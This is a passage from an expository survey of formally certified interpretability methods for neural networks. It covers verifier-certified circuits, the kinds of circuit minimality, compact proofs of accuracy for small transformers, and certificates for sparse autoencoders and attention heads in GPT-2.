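| Digits (MNIST) | 34 | 0.01 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 0.001 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 72.4% | 17 min |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 0.005 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 90.5% | 3 min |

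The failure rates exclude the 1% to 5% of cases where the verifier ran out of time. (The paper gives 31 neurons for the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

Certification added only about one to three components, but it took minutes, while the simpler check took less than half a second. The simpler check was a weak baseline because it tested no other points in the region. A search for failures near the three images would presumably have rejected many of the same circuits, though it would not have proved anything about those that passed.

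For the three classifiers, the certificate bounds only the score of the correct class, so the circuit could still score another class higher. The failure rate depends heavily on which property the circuit must preserve. When Hadad and colleagues required the digit circuits to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 27% of the uncertified circuits failed. When they required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the network's, 94% failed, and certified circuits needed 28 of the 34 neurons.

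The regions are also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the region around a traffic sign image contains no other 8-bit image. Larger regions need larger circuits. Raising the radius for digits from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the average size of a certified circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8.

Patching robustness gave similar results. Between 37% and 67% of circuits found by patching with zeros or average activations failed certification, and certified circuits took 3 to 90 minutes to find. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters. However, the test is easy to pass when the patching region is small. At a radius of zero, the patched values are the network's own activations on x, so even an empty circuit passes.

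### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that passes, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate these meanings using a network with two input bits, x₁ and x₂, and six components: v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0. The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, so the output is x₂. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four inputs.

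| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example | Why it fails the next requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | all six | v₆ can go |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | v₂ and v₃ can go together |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | v₁ alone is smaller |
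| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ | |

The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is also locally minimal. A greedy search that tries the components in order removes v₆ and then stops at this circuit, which has five components although one would be enough. In general, repeating the greedy search until it can remove no more components guarantees only local minimality.

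A single greedy pass does guarantee subset-minimality if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller faithful circuit that lacked some component c. When the search tested removing c, the remaining components included that smaller circuit, so they were faithful by monotonicity and the search would have removed c. Faithfulness isn't monotonic in the XOR network, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

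Hadad and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added. The definition of faithfulness must require both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region must contain the input region, and any values that components can take separately must also be able to occur together. Under these conditions, adding a component replaces a patched value with a computed one that was already an allowed patch.

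The third condition is very restrictive. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so the two layers' activations cannot vary independently unless the second layer is constant throughout the region. Each patched component could instead be allowed to vary independently over an interval wide enough to contain any value it could compute. This would make faithfulness monotonic but harder to satisfy, so circuits would probably be larger.

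Finding a cardinally minimal circuit, the smallest one that is faithful, requires a different search. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the full network breaks faithfulness. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit contains at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection with this property is the smallest faithful circuit. Using only blocking sets of up to three components gives a lower bound on that circuit's size. In tests on 50 digits, no circuit was smaller than this bound, and some greedy circuits matched it.

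Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be unique. Like the two-path network in the previous section, the XOR network has more than one: v₁ alone, and four pairs that combine v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the discovery method returns a stable circuit when the dataset changes, but a stable circuit could still produce different outputs from the network.

### How hard the search is

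Quasi-minimality comes from a 2025 paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham on the computational complexity of circuit discovery. According to Hadad and colleagues, that paper's method finds quasi-minimal circuits by binary search. The search puts the components in order and removes the first half, then removes more if the rest is still faithful and fewer if it isn't. For the 32,491 connections in Mahale's graph of GPT-2 Small, this would take about 15 checks, compared with 32,491 for one greedy pass. But the result can be poor. On the XOR network, the search stops after two checks and returns all six components.

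Hadad and colleagues also cite the 2025 paper among results showing that explanations with formal guarantees are often intractable to compute. Part of the difficulty is the number of candidates, since the 72 filters of the CIFAR-10 network have about 5 × 10^21 subsets. Checking each candidate can also be hard, because exact verification of networks built from piecewise linear functions is NP-hard. The greedy search avoids trying every subset, but it still has to run checks, which averaged about 41 seconds per filter on CIFAR-10.

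### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove results about model performance across all inputs instead of small regions. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no other layers, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64^4 (16.8 million) possible inputs.

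In these models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into programs that compute a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights. A proof consists of a theorem that the program never overestimates the accuracy of any model of this design, plus a record of running the program on one model. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that record.

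| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores and the path around the head | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| Use the cheapest error bounds for both simplifications | 2^21 | 28.3% |

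The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. It relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the input 7, 20, 50, 31, the proof only has to check inputs that keep the maximum, 50, and the final number, 31, and use at most one other number from the original four.

Shorter proofs have to use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of the model contributes −10y and another contributes 10y plus or minus 1, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is never below −1. But minimising the parts separately gives −11, because it uses y = 1 for the first part (−10) and y = 0 for the second (−1). Moving the average of the second part, 10y, into the first part before minimising gives the correct −1. This trick raised the bound for the third proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%.

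Small errors are a bigger obstacle. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and one simple component of the product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so that component alone approximates the product accurately. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice.

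Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations, where the tightness of the bound measures accuracy and the length of the proof measures simplicity. But a low bound doesn't necessarily mean a bad explanation, since the trick above doubled the bound while the account of how the model works stayed essentially the same.

### Extending the proofs

Later work covers other small models. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies a model whose MLP, a block of neurons that processes each position separately, adds numbers by approximating an integral. Checking the MLP on every input takes computation proportional to the number of inputs times the number of parameters. The goal is a proof that needs computation closer to their sum. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues wrote compact proofs for networks that combine elements of a mathematical group in *Towards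 a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), their more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without a longer proof.

Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. The 2026 paper outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from one set of features. If layer l can magnify a difference by at most a factor K and its own approximation adds an error e, the error bound is

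ε(l) = K · ε(l−1) + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound reaches 41 after 12 layers. With K = 1 it would be 0.12.

Much of the error term e comes from interactions between features. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, and counts the contributions of the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders trained on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of the total. Penalising the other features' contributions during training raised this share to 80%, but increased reconstruction error by 20%. Even so, the bound is vacuous for the whole model and informative only for individual MLP layers.

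### Certificates inside language models

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply a verifier to sparse autoencoders for language models. They replace words in a sentence with synonyms, record the resulting activations at one layer, and form a set containing these activations and every point between them. The verifier then bounds the autoencoder's largest error on that set.

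For GPT-2's layer 1, the bound was typically below 1, about as large as some of the differences that rewording causes in the model's activations. Later layers had larger error bounds, and looseness is not the only reason, because the errors that attacks found grew too. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with the verifier in the loop cut the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. Ladner and Althoff also report bounds for four other model families. The largest model, Gemma 2 2B, has two billion parameters.

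Each bound covers one layer. Combining the bounds into a proof for the whole model requires every possible output of one block to fall inside the region certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is about five times too small.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies what individual attention heads attend to. Two first-layer heads in GPT-2 Small belong to the published circuit for indirect object identification because they attend to an earlier copy of a repeated name. When every coordinate of the word embeddings could shift by up to 0.0005, one head provably kept its main target on all 60 test prompts, while the other provably kept its main target on only one.

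By their calibration, a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 covers only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so these regions contain no other text. They extend the method to later layers and to GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. There the calculation uses an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so the result is good evidence but not a full proof.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) modified a model so that he could prove results on real prompts. He started with a network the size of GPT-2 Small, with attention and activation functions that are easier to verify, then removed its normalisation layers and replaced an attention head with a short program. The resulting circuit has three connections and decides whether to close a quotation with a single or double mark. Using exact arithmetic, he proved that it chooses correctly on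 all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that small changes to its final activations cannot alter the choice.

Running the 1,280 prompts would establish the first of these facts, but the second needs a proof. The model also has other ways to reach the answer, since removing the two attention heads first selected for the circuit left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that got every held-out prompt right kept all 144 attention heads.

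None of these certificates shows that a short explanation matches an unmodified large language model from prompt to output, even on a small set of ordinary prompts. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) also describes verifier-based circuits and compact proofs as limited to small models.

### Certifying a list of interactions

A certificate doesn't require the network to be sparse. If no small circuit works, the search returns a large one, as it did for patching on CIFAR-10, and the proof is still valid. But sparsity can make a proof shorter. Gross and colleagues could skip most of the attention calculation because one component dominated it, and a crosscoder proof takes less computation when one feature dominates each neuron.

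The stacking method could in principle certify a list of AND or parity interactions too. A verifier could let each word's embedding vary continuously between its normal and neutral values, and bound the difference between the network and the surrogate. That region contains all 2^n masks, so a proof would also cover the rare exceptions that random tests miss. But the proof would have to cover the full distance from each word to its neutral value, while the GPT-2 certificates for attention heads cover less than a tenth of the distance from one token to the next.
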